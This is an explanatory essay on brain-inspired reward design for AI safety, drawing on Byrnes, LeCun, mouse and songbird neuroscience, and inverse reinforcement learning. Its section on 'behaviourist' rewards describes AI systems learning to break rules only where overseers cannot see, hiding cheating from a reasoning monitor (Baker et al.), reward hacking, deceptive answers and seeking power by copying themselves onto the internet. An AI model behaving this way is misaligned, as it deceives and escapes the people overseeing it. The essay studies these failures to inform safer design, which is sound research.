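Byrnes is confident in the assumption mainly because it has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. That is weak support, because he chose the facts and devised the explanations himself. His model could still be right if the cortex contained a few innate templates. It would count strongly against the model if the cortex contained innate versions of the concepts that set off social reactions, because the brain would then have little need for Thought Assessors.

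### How much of a value is learned

Beren Millidge, who has also worked on neuroscience and AI alignment, agrees with much of this picture but thinks learned concepts account for more of what people value. In his view, people acquire ideas such as justice largely through language and from the society around them. Innate rewards influence which of these ideas people come to care about, but leave much of this undetermined.

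In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that every human motive comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. He says that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, always received a reward of 0, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and others that control aggression.

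The MuZero example shows that a learner of this kind needs a reward before it wants anything, but not how precisely the reward determines what it ends up wanting. Two people with identical laughter circuits can enjoy different jokes because they have learned different things about what is threatening and what is safe. So Byrnes could be right that the circuit is necessary, and Millidge could be right that it explains little about why someone finds a particular joke funny.

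The difference affects what AI designers should copy. Millidge thinks most dangerous human traits, such as the pursuit of status and power, come from innate drives, so he would prefer to leave those drives out. A system could instead learn human values from what people write and do. Byrnes would expect such a system to understand justice without caring about it. He points to intelligent people with psychopathic traits, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but aren't moved by the answers. This is a reasonable warning, but these people still have drives, and an AI system trained to imitate people might acquire some human motives along with human concepts.

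### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, who led much of the work on convolutional networks, proposed a similar division for machines in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His system would use a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The cost has two parts:

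```
total cost = intrinsic cost (fixed) + critic's estimate of intrinsic cost still to come (learned)
```

The designer sets the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. The critic learns from memory. Suppose a robot has an intrinsic cost of 10 when its battery is empty and 0 otherwise. Its memory contains one entry from when it was far from the charger with 20% battery, and another from an hour later, when the battery was empty. Training on this pair teaches the critic to assign a high cost to the earlier situation. The robot then heads for the charger before its battery runs out.

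The intrinsic cost corresponds to Byrnes's steering subsystem, and the critic to the Thought Assessor for valence. Byrnes adds many other predictors that feed back into the fixed circuits. These predictors matter if a designer wants the robot to respond to a friend's distress, because a fixed cost function must somehow recognise distress in a world model that the robot has learned for itself. Battery charge doesn't pose this difficulty because a sensor can measure it directly.

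Much of the work since 2022 has gone into the world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up an object and put it somewhere else. A person set the goal by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the cost was the distance between the network's internal representations of that picture and of the predicted outcome. This tests planning with a learned model, but the robot system had no permanent drives and no critic, so it provides little evidence about whether LeCun's cost module would work.

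In 2023 Byrnes objected that LeCun's proposal leaves its most important part open, because nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to make a powerful system care about people. He makes the same criticism of Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex in order to build intelligent machines. Hawkins argues that a cortex by itself has no goals and is therefore as harmless as a map. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex, so the machine's safety depends on what designers attach to it. That criticism of Hawkins seems right. LeCun at least includes the fixed part in his design and suggests several kinds of drive for it, but he hasn't yet turned them into a tested reward function.

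### What to put in the reward function

Byrnes expects *brain-like AGI*, a machine that matches human abilities by using learning algorithms similar to the brain's, to have a place in its code for a reward function. He sorts the drives that could go there into those that intelligence requires, other human drives, and drives unlike anything in nature.

He includes curiosity in the first group, at least early in training, when a system knows too little to see that information is useful. Later it could seek information because that helps with its work. Curiosity alone might lead the system to study the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to pay attention to people and language. Newborns seem to have an innate tendency to look at faces. An engineer could get a similar effect with a simple program that detects speech.

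Hunger, disgust and the instincts behind friendship belong to the second group. Byrnes thinks intelligence doesn't depend on the social instincts, because people who largely lack some of them can still be highly capable. If he is right, developers could build a very capable system without first understanding how kindness works in the brain, and competition would give them a reason to skip that step.

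The remaining group includes drives that are easy to program, such as increasing a bank account's balance. A weak system with this reward might do useful work, but a stronger one might discover that it can borrow money or break into the bank's computers. Chen and Macosko describe a similar failure in a program that played a boat-racing game and got a higher score by circling endlessly to collect bonuses than by finishing the race.

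Rewards set by evolution can fail when the world changes. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. A fixed steering subsystem in an AI could preserve an outdated rule in the same way.

Unlike evolution, engineers can examine a trained network and look for the neurons that represent a concept. They could also build a rough equivalent of a Thought Assessor by training a small classifier on the network's internal activity, as Kim and Choi did to find hidden knowledge. Byrnes doubts this will be enough for a brain-like system. Some of what it learns may be impossible to describe, and there may be millions of items to check, which would keep changing while the system runs. A company that kept pausing its system to inspect it could fall behind a less careful competitor.

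Inspection can still be useful despite these difficulties, since a designer might need to find only a few important concepts. But if the classifier were used as a reward, the system could learn thoughts that the classifier scores as kind without becoming any kinder. Real brains may have the same problem. Their innate circuits can overrule a prediction, but this is only a partial defence because they need some other evidence that the prediction is wrong.

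### Language models without a steering subsystem

Marblestone notes that many AI researchers don't expect general intelligence to need a brain-like design. A large enough language model might store so much knowledge that it wouldn't have to keep learning, and it might predict the world well without a separate world model. If so, he writes, Byrnes's theory would have little relevance to AI safety.

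Byrnes thinks language models are a different case because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. In his view, this helps them follow instructions sensibly but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. For example, he says they couldn't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He wrote this in January 2026, and models have improved quickly since. Their inability to do it then is weak evidence of a permanent limit, and the example supports his view only while models keep failing at such long projects.

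Language models also weaken the case for Thought Assessors more directly. A genome can't refer to a friend in words, but a developer can write "be honest with the user" and ask another language model to score the answers. Because the scoring model has already learned what those words mean, this avoids much of the grounding problem, although the developer still has to check that the scores reflect honesty and not just the appearance of it.

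Chen and Macosko see the usual order of training as a weakness. Developers first build a powerful learner and only then adjust it with human feedback, whereas an animal has varied drives from the start. Chen and Macosko suggest that current AI may lack a sufficiently detailed objective. But adding more drives wouldn't necessarily help, because each new term in a reward function gives the designer another chance to make a mistake. The order of training may even be an advantage, since a language model already has a concept of honesty when reward training begins, while a newborn animal has to build its concepts as it goes.

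Byrnes's concern becomes more relevant to language models as developers rely more on reward. A model that learns to write software mainly by imitating programmers may also pick up their idea of a proper solution. If it instead learns mainly by trying millions of approaches and keeping those that pass the tests, its behaviour depends much more on what the tests reward, whether or not its design resembles a brain.

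## Sympathy and approval as reward signals

Byrnes's proposal for an AI's reward function starts from the fact that people sometimes care about each other. If innate signals in the brain produce this concern, researchers could find them, leave out the harmful ones and write the rest into the AI's code. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls for a research field to work out which reward functions, if any, would keep a capable learner from ruthlessly seeking power.

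### A need for company in the hypothalamus

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied loneliness in mice at Catherine Dulac's Harvard laboratory. They took adult females that shared a cage with their sisters, housed them alone for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes and measured how long they interacted. They chose females because males might have fought or mated.

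In all six strains, mice sought more contact after isolation, and longer isolation led to more contact. The effect levelled off after five days, and an hour together satisfied the need. Isolated mice in the most sensitive strain didn't investigate objects more than other mice or seem more anxious, so isolation appears to create a need for company specifically.

The team then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active during isolation and quietened soon after a companion arrived. Another group became active at the reunion. Switching on the isolation neurons with light made mice that already had company interact more. Switching them on before a meeting also increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice avoided a chamber where the light switched these neurons on, which suggests the activity is unpleasant.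 Switching the neurons off in isolated mice reduced the rebound in contact. Each test used 7 to 11 mice, but the opposite effects of switching the neurons on and off are good evidence that they help cause the need for company.

Mice seem to detect company mainly by touch. The most sensitive strain goes blind, and a version with restored sight reacted just as strongly. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, gentle touch activates the reunion neurons, which inhibit the isolation neurons. A simple sensation therefore helps signal to an innate circuit that a companion is present.

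The experiment shows that the hypothalamus can contain a specific social drive, in this case for company, but it doesn't show that the hypothalamus contains a drive to care about a companion's welfare. Byrnes himself assigns loneliness to a different circuit from the one he thinks produces compassion.

### Sympathy reward

Byrnes first described his compassion circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he divides its output into four kinds of reward. The kind depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

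| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone you admire | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

*Sympathy reward* is positive when a friend seems happy and negative when a friend seems to be suffering. It trains people to relieve suffering, and Byrnes thinks it is also a large part of why moral principles against suffering feel right.

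News of a friend's illness can be painful even when the friend is far away. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, closing your eyes would solve the problem. People stay uneasy with their eyes closed because believing that a spider is nearby also triggers the innate reaction, through learned predictors such as his Thought Assessors.

A simplified version of his account shows how sympathy can go wrong:

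```
sympathy reward = relation * importance * how the other person seems to feel
```

The relation is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and the reward is 0 if you aren't thinking of a person at all. If a friend with an importance of 0.8 is in pain at a level of −10, your reward is −8. You can improve it in several ways:

| Response | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Help until the pain stops | 0 |
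| Look away and think about something else | 0 |
| Stop seeing the sufferer as a person | 0 |
| Convince yourself that they are fine | 0 |
| Decide that they hardly matter (importance 0.1) | −1 |
| Come to see them as an enemy | +8 |

Helping a suffering friend takes effort, so sympathy alone often makes looking away more rewarding. Dehumanising the friend also increases reward, and becoming hostile to them increases it most. Each of these responses resembles wireheading because it improves the reward signal without improving the friend's condition.

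Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend than that some people don't. He suggests that anxiety keeps drawing attention back to the problem, that love and other drives play a part, and that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

Sympathy can also go too far. People may spend effort on the welfare of a teddy bear, or help one person at the expense of many others. Sympathy even gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink after the friend has refused to take one.

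### Approval reward

*Approval reward* is positive when a friend or someone you admire feels good while thinking about or dealing with you. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this reward trains people to be helpful and to follow the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

Imagining someone's approval produces a weaker form of the reward that comes from receiving it. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and he identifies the feeling with pride. This could explain why a person returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching.

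The same reward also encourages people to claim credit, hide problems, seek status and say what others want to hear. It can train almost any behaviour, depending on whom a person admires. For example, someone whose friends admire ruthlessness gets approval for being ruthless.

A reader questioned whether approval could explain why people punish those who break norms, since punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts could start the pattern. For example, two sisters who want different dinners get angry with each other. From such conflicts, everyone learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and people can then win approval by getting angry at the right targets.

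The reply is plausible, but it shows how flexible the theory is. One circuit with two relations and an adjustable importance can account for kindness, indifference and cruelty, so everyday examples hardly test it. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the cells that would represent friend and enemy. Finding those cells and switching them on and off, as Liu and colleagues did with the isolation neurons, would be a much better test.

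### Why scoring behaviour could teach concealment

Most reward functions in AI score only a system's outward actions and their effects. Byrnes calls these "behaviourist", after the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour. Examples include game scores and the reward in human-feedback training, where the reward model scores only the finished answer. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually teach a capable learner to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

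He starts from the problem of imperfect supervision. A system learns to follow a rule partly by breaking it and losing reward, but no overseer catches every breach, so a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught stealing.

Suppose that breaking a rule earns 1 extra point if nobody notices and costs 10 if someone does, and that overseers can't see what happens in one situation out of ten:

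| Policy | Average extra reward per situation |
|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 |
| Always break it | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9 |
| Break it only in blind spots | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner earns the most reward by breaking the rule only in blind spots. Byrnes expects a capable learner to find this policy because learners already handle such exceptions. For example, a program playing Pac-Man can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. "Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", but Byrnes thinks a preference for simplicity matters only when the evidence supports both equally, and here the exception earns more reward.

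Byrnes then argues that the motive will spread from small breaches to large ones. A child who enjoys climbing trees may want to go to space despite never having been there. Similarly, a system that has benefited from small undetected breaches might want to copy itself onto the internet and gather power there, if it were sure of getting away with it. Byrnes makes no claim here about whether the system would ever get the chance.

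Developers could give the system fake opportunities to misbehave and penalise it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks this would mainly teach the system to recognise such traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would walk out if the guards disappeared. But the analogy is partly circular, because the prisoner wanted freedom before any punishment, whereas training helps form the AI's wants.

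Another reader replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the system can't exploit their mistakes systematically. The example supports this, since a breach increases reward on average only if the system is at least 91% sure that nobody will notice. A system that can't predict the overseers' blind spots that well does best by following the rule. Byrnes answered that some breaches would still earn reward, and that even a few could create the unwanted motive.

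The same reader pointed out that a plan to gain power must produce its benefits within the period the reward covers, which is short in current training. Byrnes replied that people plan over much longer periods than they have experienced, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

Byrnes accepts that human-feedback training hasn't made today's language models want to launch coups, which he again attributes to their reliance on pretraining. He explains how behaviourist rewards could produce concealment, but offers no experiment showing that they must. The more modest conclusion that they might do so fits the evidence better than his claim that such reward functions are "doomed".

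### Rewarding what a system is thinking

Byrnes contrasts this with a thought experiment about people. An all-powerful being offers to give your spouse a small bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody will ever find out, so no outside observer could penalise you for accepting. Byrnes says he would still refuse. In his view, this is because the reward function responds to a person's beliefs about how the aliens are doing, so the thought of harming them is itself unpleasant.

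An AI could have a similar reward if developers detected certain thoughts in its internal activity. In the rule-breaking example, suppose the system loses 5 points for the thought "this will hurt the user". Breaking the rule in a blind spot then earns 1 − 5 = −4, so the system has a reason to follow the rule even there.

Access to internal states isn't enough to make a reward safe. A curiosity reward also depends on an internal state, what the system knows, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. The system might also learn to disguise its thoughts. If it represents a theft as "moving unused funds" and the detector doesn't react, the reward returns to 1. People do something similar when they stop seeing a sufferer as a person. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that a system could fake the internal sign of sincerity just as it could fool an outside judge, and Byrnes partly agreed.

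An experiment on written reasoning shows that a model can learn to evade a detector used in its training. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough training, the model often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. A detector inside the network might keep working for longer, because most internal activity is harder to change than written reasoning, but training would still reward the model for evading it.

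A more general objection is that any reward ends up as a single number, and a capable learner may find situations in which the number is high but the result is bad. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes expects this to happen if developers keep training the system's reactions on new labels, because the system will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the developers intended. If they stop training, the reactions go out of date, like the gosling's "mother" predictor. He finds both options unattractive but leans towards continuing to train.

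One commenter proposes making the system pessimistic about whatever it is unsure of, for example by subtracting five standard deviations from its estimate of a reward. A familiar plan with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores 5, while an unfamiliar plan with an estimate of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 scores −50. The system would have a reason to investigate the unfamiliar plan safely before trying it. This helps only if the system is uncertain in the cases where its reward is wrong, and a thought detector that has been fooled may give a wrong score with little uncertainty.

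### Editing the signals for an AI

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers which reward function he would suggest to someone who had already built a ruthless brain-like AI. He would keep sympathy and approval and leave out the two rewards for dealing with enemies. The simplest way would be to fix the AI's relation to everyone at "friend". The AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But an AI without spite might fail to recognise it in others, because in his theory people understand others partly by briefly simulating their feelings.

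He wouldn't use sympathy alone, because a powerful system that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval should counteract this by making the system respect what people want and take pride in behaving well. But a system that wanted only approval might flatter people, or brainwash them into admiring it.

To build these signals, developers would need to do three things:

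- They would have to find the system's concepts of human emotions and label them, probably by examining its internal activity.
- They would have to make the system pay attention to people.
- They would have to connect those concepts to reward while the system watches videos of people and talks with them.

Developers could choose whose approval matters to an AI, a choice parents don't have with their teenagers. Byrnes still doubts that this would produce honesty, because seeming honest wins approval just as well. He prefers an indirect route, in which a system that innately dislikes confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same.

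It isn't clear that such pride would survive in a system far more powerful than the people around it. Human honesty may depend partly on a small risk of being caught. Byrnes thinks some motives can survive without that risk, but only if developers set them up in the right way, and he claims only that the plan might work.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether developers need to copy human drives. On this view, an AI's principles can be quite unlike human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. This is easier to achieve than a full set of human social instincts, but developers must still predict what those situations will be.

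### Self-other overlap and mirror neurons

Some researchers have tried to build something like empathy by changing a network's internal representations instead of its reward. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (December 2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio fine-tuned language models so that a prompt about the model and a matching prompt about someone else produced similar internal activity. They drew on empathy research suggesting that people represent themselves and others in partly overlapping ways.

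In the main test, a would-be burglar asks the model which room to go to, and the model can protect a valuable object by recommending the wrong room. The training greatly reduced deceptive answers:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

These figures come from the team that developed the method, and all three models are now old.

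The test measured only the model's answers, although the training changed more than their wording. If a model processes "where should the burglar look?" much as it processes "where should I look?", it will name the room with the valuable object whether or not it cares about anyone, and a model that cared about the owner might well mislead the burglar.

A better test of motive would use cases where another person needs something different from what the model would choose for itself. Researchers could also reward the model for deception afterwards and see whether its honesty lasts. Byrnes's account gives reason to doubt that it would, because he thinks a learned desire persists only while it continues to predict reward. If the model earns more reward by distinguishing itself from others, it will probably learn to do so again.

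Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for overlap that arises during ordinary training. Mirror neurons, first found in macaques, fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. For a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick trained small neural networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad, where losing energy stands for distress, and used an index to compare each network's activity across pairs of situations.

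Wyrick reports that shared patterns appeared when the network was a suitable size and the game linked the two players' fates. An oversized network can memorise each situation separately, but a smaller one has to reuse what it has learned. Wyrick also reports that the shared patterns supported cooperative behaviour.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Wyrick trained them by supervised learning, which uses correct outputs rather than rewards. They could therefore represent another player's distress without being motivated to relieve it, much as a torturer can know that someone is in pain without wanting to help. In Zador's terms, the study is more about knowing than caring.

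### Favouritism without enemies

Favouritism would remain even without the rewards for dealing with enemies, because sympathy depends on how important another person seems. Suppose an AI gives its user an importance of 1 and each stranger an importance of 0.1. An action that raises the user's welfare by 2 and lowers that of ten strangers by 1 each gives a reward of 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the AI takes it, although the total harm is five times the benefit. If everyone had an importance of 1, the same action would give a reward of −8.

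Human empathy has this problem too. Wyrick, reviewing earlier research, notes that sharing other people's feelings can bias people towards their own group, or lead them to avoid a sufferer to escape discomfort. Deliberately taking another person's perspective can reduce these effects. A designer could give every person equal importance, but would also have to decide who counts as a person. Byrnes worries that an AI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or might care so much about teddy bears that it neglects people.

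A system that wants approval from people who admire cruelty has a reason to be cruel, even if it has no enemies and takes no pleasure in suffering. Developers could choose kinder people for the system to admire, but it would then depend on those people's judgement, including their blind spots about who deserves sympathy.

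## Measuring the brain's reward function

Byrnes worked out his sympathy and approval rewards largely from everyday behaviour. It would be better to measure what the brain rewards and then copy the useful parts into AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a plan for doing this.

They prefer to copy objectives rather than circuits, because an objective doesn't depend on the hardware that implements it. Like Byrnes, they would copy only some of the brain's rewards, leaving out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy.

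The plan has three approaches: comparing trained networks with neural recordings, inferring rewards from behaviour or dopamine, and cataloguing the drives people share with other animals.

### Comparing trained networks with brains

Suppose researchers want to know what the visual cortex optimises. They train one network to name objects and another on a different objective, then show the same photographs to both networks and to a monkey. For each network, they fit linear regressions that predict each recorded neuron's firing from the activity of the network's units, and test them on new photographs. If one network's units predict the firing better, its objective may be closer to the brain's.

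Researchers have used this method to learn a lot about how brains represent the world. For example, they found that deep networks match visual cortex better than older computer-vision methods do. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks many networks this way. Steadily rising scores might lead researchers towards the right objective, but Mineault and colleagues found that the visual scores on nine datasets had stayed flat for six years. Other machine-learning benchmarks often go from hard to solved in less time.

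The flat scores could just mean that the tested networks are too similar, since engineers built most of them for practical tasks. A bigger problem is that networks with different objectives often score equally well. One study recorded brain activity in people listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted that activity equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English and their brains had not learned by translating German.

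Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to fur. A network that names animals and one that learns to recognise two halves of the same photograph both need a fur detector. A regression can use either network's detector to predict the neuron's response perfectly, so the match reveals a useful feature but not the objective that produced it. Too little data makes the objective even harder to identify. With 1,000 network units and only 500 photographs, many different regressions fit equally well, and small changes to the scoring method can reorder the ranking of networks.

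Mineault and colleagues suggest choosing images on which the networks differ, testing a wider range of objectives, and checking the results by intervening in real brains. Better tests could distinguish some objectives. But even knowing the visual cortex's objective exactly would mostly explain how an animal learns to see rather than what it wants, since a monkey uses the same vision to find food and to avoid snakes.

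### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Two years later, he and Andrew Ng showed that several reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour, as *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts.

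If a rat always turns left, where the food is, the reward for food might be 1 or 10. The reward might also be 0 for everything, because every policy would then be equally good. Researchers need an extra rule to choose among these reward functions. Ng and Russell chose the one under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A later approach keeps the predicted behaviour as random as the data allow, to avoid favouring any one explanation more than necessary.

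Real animals also make mistakes, and a researcher has to assume how often. A common assumption is

```
P(left) / P(right) = exp((value of left - value of right) / T)
```

where T measures how randomly the animal chooses. A rat that goes left nine times in ten has a ratio of 9, so the difference in value divided by T must be about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 with a T of 1, or 0.22 with a T of 0.1. From these choices alone, nobody can distinguish a careless rat with a strong preference from a careful rat with a weak one.

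Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards inferred from behaviour with measured dopamine. They used other researchers' data on mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. Those researchers had recorded dopamine in the striatum while the mice explored, and had divided the behaviour into short units, such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues used only the behaviour to infer a range of possible rewards for each switch from one unit to another.

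The average inferred rewards had a real but weak correlation with average dopamine, about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The best version assumed a lopsided distribution of rewards because dopamine signals are known to be lopsided, so some of the resemblance in shape came from that assumption. Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a reward function compatible with the data and their assumptions, not the mice's true one.

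The analysis covered just ten units of behaviour. Mineault and colleagues consider it a major weakness of inverse reinforcement learning that it is hard to scale up. They also note that studies usually infer the reward from behaviour and then compare it with the brain, as Wu's team did. Using neural recordings during the inference might rule out some of the candidate rewards.

### How a songbird judges its own song

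The best evidence about how a brain computes a learned reward comes from zebra finches. A young male typically memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age, then practises, with no food reward for singing well, until his own song stabilises at about 90 days.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made finches hear themselves sing wrong notes. A computer detected a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, at random, a little under half the time, played a 50-millisecond sound over it at the volume of normal song. In 10 of the 26 birds, the sound was a piece of the bird's own song from a different point in the song.

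The team recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, and 17 of them responded to the errors. After a distorted syllable, these neurons' firing fell by 75% on average. When the computer left the syllable alone, their firing rose by 77% just after the distortion would have come. The team could confirm that 14 of the recorded neurons sent fibres to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia used for song, and 13 of these signalled errors.

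In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about 50% of the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable has a reward of 1 and a distorted one a reward of 0, the bird should expect 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second:

| | Predicted error | Change in firing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean syllable, often distorted | +0.5 | +67% |
| Clean syllable, rarely distorted | +0.2 | +22% |
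| Distorted syllable, often distorted | −0.5 | −59% |
| Distorted syllable, rarely distorted | −0.8 | −63% |

The increases in firing fit the prediction well, but the decreases were all about the same size as each other, perhaps because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. Other dopamine neurons also encode bad surprises less precisely than good ones.

When the researchers played clean and distorted recordings to birds that weren't singing, the neurons responded to both in the same way, so the noise wasn't simply unpleasant. A sound is therefore good or bad only in relation to what the bird is trying to sing at that moment. To judge it, the brain must compare what the bird hears with a stored target, so this reward depends on memory in a way that the reward for juice doesn't.

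Gadagkar and colleagues didn't alter the birds' memory of the tutor, so the link to the tutor comes from other evidence that finches learn their songs by copying. In the same issue of Science, Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but kept the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. The target therefore seems to combine a learned song with some innate timing.

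Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male birds as they practised normally, without distortion. For each of 25 syllables, they measured how close each attempt came to the bird's own adult version, relative to the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine in Area X rose after the best attempts by this measure for 24 of the syllables and fell after the worst for all 25. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to shift towards variations that had been followed by more dopamine.

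This strongly suggests that dopamine guides practice, but it is weaker evidence of what the target is. If dopamine had rewarded some other sound, the song would have moved towards that sound, and attempts close to the adult version would still have come with more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues partly address this by showing that when a bird was adding an element from its tutor's syllable, attempts containing that element came with higher dopamine. They didn't switch dopamine on or off during development, although earlier experiments had changed adult birds' pitch that way.

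Nobody knows exactly how the brain compares a note with the memory of the tutor's song. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes a pathway to the dopamine neurons from an area that carries auditory signals. *Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 preprint by Gong, Duarte and colleagues, proposes that a single circuit both stores the song and detects mistakes. While the young bird listens to its tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the sound it expects at each moment. Suppose a tutor's note activates two sound channels at 0.8 and 0.2. If the bird later sings the same note, nothing is left after cancellation. A note that activates the channels at 0.5 and 0.6 instead leaves −0.3 and 0.4, and the total size of these leftovers, 0.7, could serve as a penalty.

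Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the model with recordings from adult finches. The best match was a version in which learning changed the connections to and from inhibitory neurons. Its error signal could also train a simple program to copy a song. This shows that the mechanism could work, but the team hasn't shown that young finches use it.

The finch is a useful example for designers because a short innate rule, roughly "sound like the adult you heard", can produce a detailed goal that no gene specifies. An AI system could similarly be rewarded for matching stored examples of good work. It would also copy any flaws in the examples, just as the fostered finches learned another species' syllables. Songs are also unusually easy to compare with a memory, sound by sound. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may compute aesthetic or cultural rewards in a similar way, but there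 is much less evidence for this.

### Why prediction errors don't reveal the reward

Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from dopamine to reward. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error is r + γV(next) − V(now), so the reward r could be calculated from the errors and the values. But dopamine recordings provide at most the errors, and many combinations of reward and value produce the same errors.

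To see why, assign any number Φ to each situation, with 0 for the end of the task. Then change the rewards and values like this:

```
new r = r + γ * Φ(next) - Φ(now)
new V = V - Φ

new error = new r + γ * new V(next) - new V(now)
          = r + γ * Φ(next) - Φ(now) + γ * V(next) - γ * Φ(next) - V(now) + Φ(now)
          = r + γ * V(next) - V(now)
          = old error
```

Every Φ cancels. For example, suppose a rat walks from the stem of the maze into an arm, then to the cup, where it eats and the trip ends. Let γ = 0.9. Partway through learning, three very different learners can have the same errors. Each value in the table belongs to the situation at the start of the step:

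| Step | Learner rewarded for food | Learner rewarded for reaching the cup | Learner with no reward | Error for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem to arm | value 0.2, reward 0 | value 0.2, reward 0 | value −0.61, reward 0 | 0.25 |
| Arm to cup | value 0.5, reward 0 | value 0.5, reward 0.9 | value −0.4, reward 0 | 0.22 |
| Eating at the cup | value 0.8, reward 1 | value −0.2, reward 0 | value −0.2, reward 0 | 0.20 |

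Setting Φ to 1 at the cup and 0 elsewhere gives the second learner. At the step from arm to cup, its error is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − 0.5 = 0.22, the same as the first learner's, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5. The third learner uses Φ values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. It predicts a bad outcome and repeatedly has a positive error when nothing happens.

More training doesn't help distinguish the three learners. The same errors change all three sets of values by the same amounts, so the next errors match too. A researcher who knew that all values started at 0 could tell the learners apart, but nobody knows the starting values in an animal's brain.

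Watching what the rat chooses doesn't solve the problem either. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this transformation, known as *potential-based reward shaping*, never changes which policy is best. Kakade and Dayan's shaping bonus for novelty is an undiscounted version of it. At the maze junction, where left is worth 0.8 pellets and right 0.2, setting Φ to 0.8 gives a reward of 0 for going left and −0.6 for going right, so a rat that seeks food and a rat that only avoids mistakes would make the same choices.

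An engineer who plans to edit the reward function needs to know which version is true, even if the best policy stays the same, because the edit depends on what each part does. For example, an engineer might try to remove the second learner's desire for food by deleting the reward for eating. That reward is already 0, so deleting it would change nothing, and the learner would still head for the cup.

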